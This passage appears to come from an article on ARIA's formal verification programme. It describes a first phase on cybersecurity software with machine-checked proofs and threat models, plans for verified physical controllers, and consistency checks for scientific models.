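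### Software before physical systems

The new programme starts with cybersecurity. Ammann sees an urgent need there and an unusually good chance of extending what formal methods can do. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He noted that results come faster in information technology than in physical systems.

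ARIA's current call asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each proof has to state its assumptions and its threat model, meaning what an attacker is able to do. Like an operating domain, a threat model sets out the conditions under which a guarantee holds, but it is often easier to observe whether those conditions are met. A firewall can inspect every message that reaches it, while the robot cannot see how slippery the floor is. A separate partner attacks the finished systems, which is useful because attackers may still find a route that the threat model omits.

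Physical systems remain a later goal. Ammann describes a possible design in which the certificate covers the combined behavior of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller. The theory teams are also still working on models that soundly over-approximate a wide range of applications.

Ammann writes that verification of scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the climate or the economy, may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. These fields combine many kinds of evidence, and researchers are often unsure what causes what. A consistency check can expose two parts of a model that assume different birth rates or count the same patients twice. But it does not bound the model's error, because an epidemic model can be free of contradictions and still predict half as many cases as actually occur.
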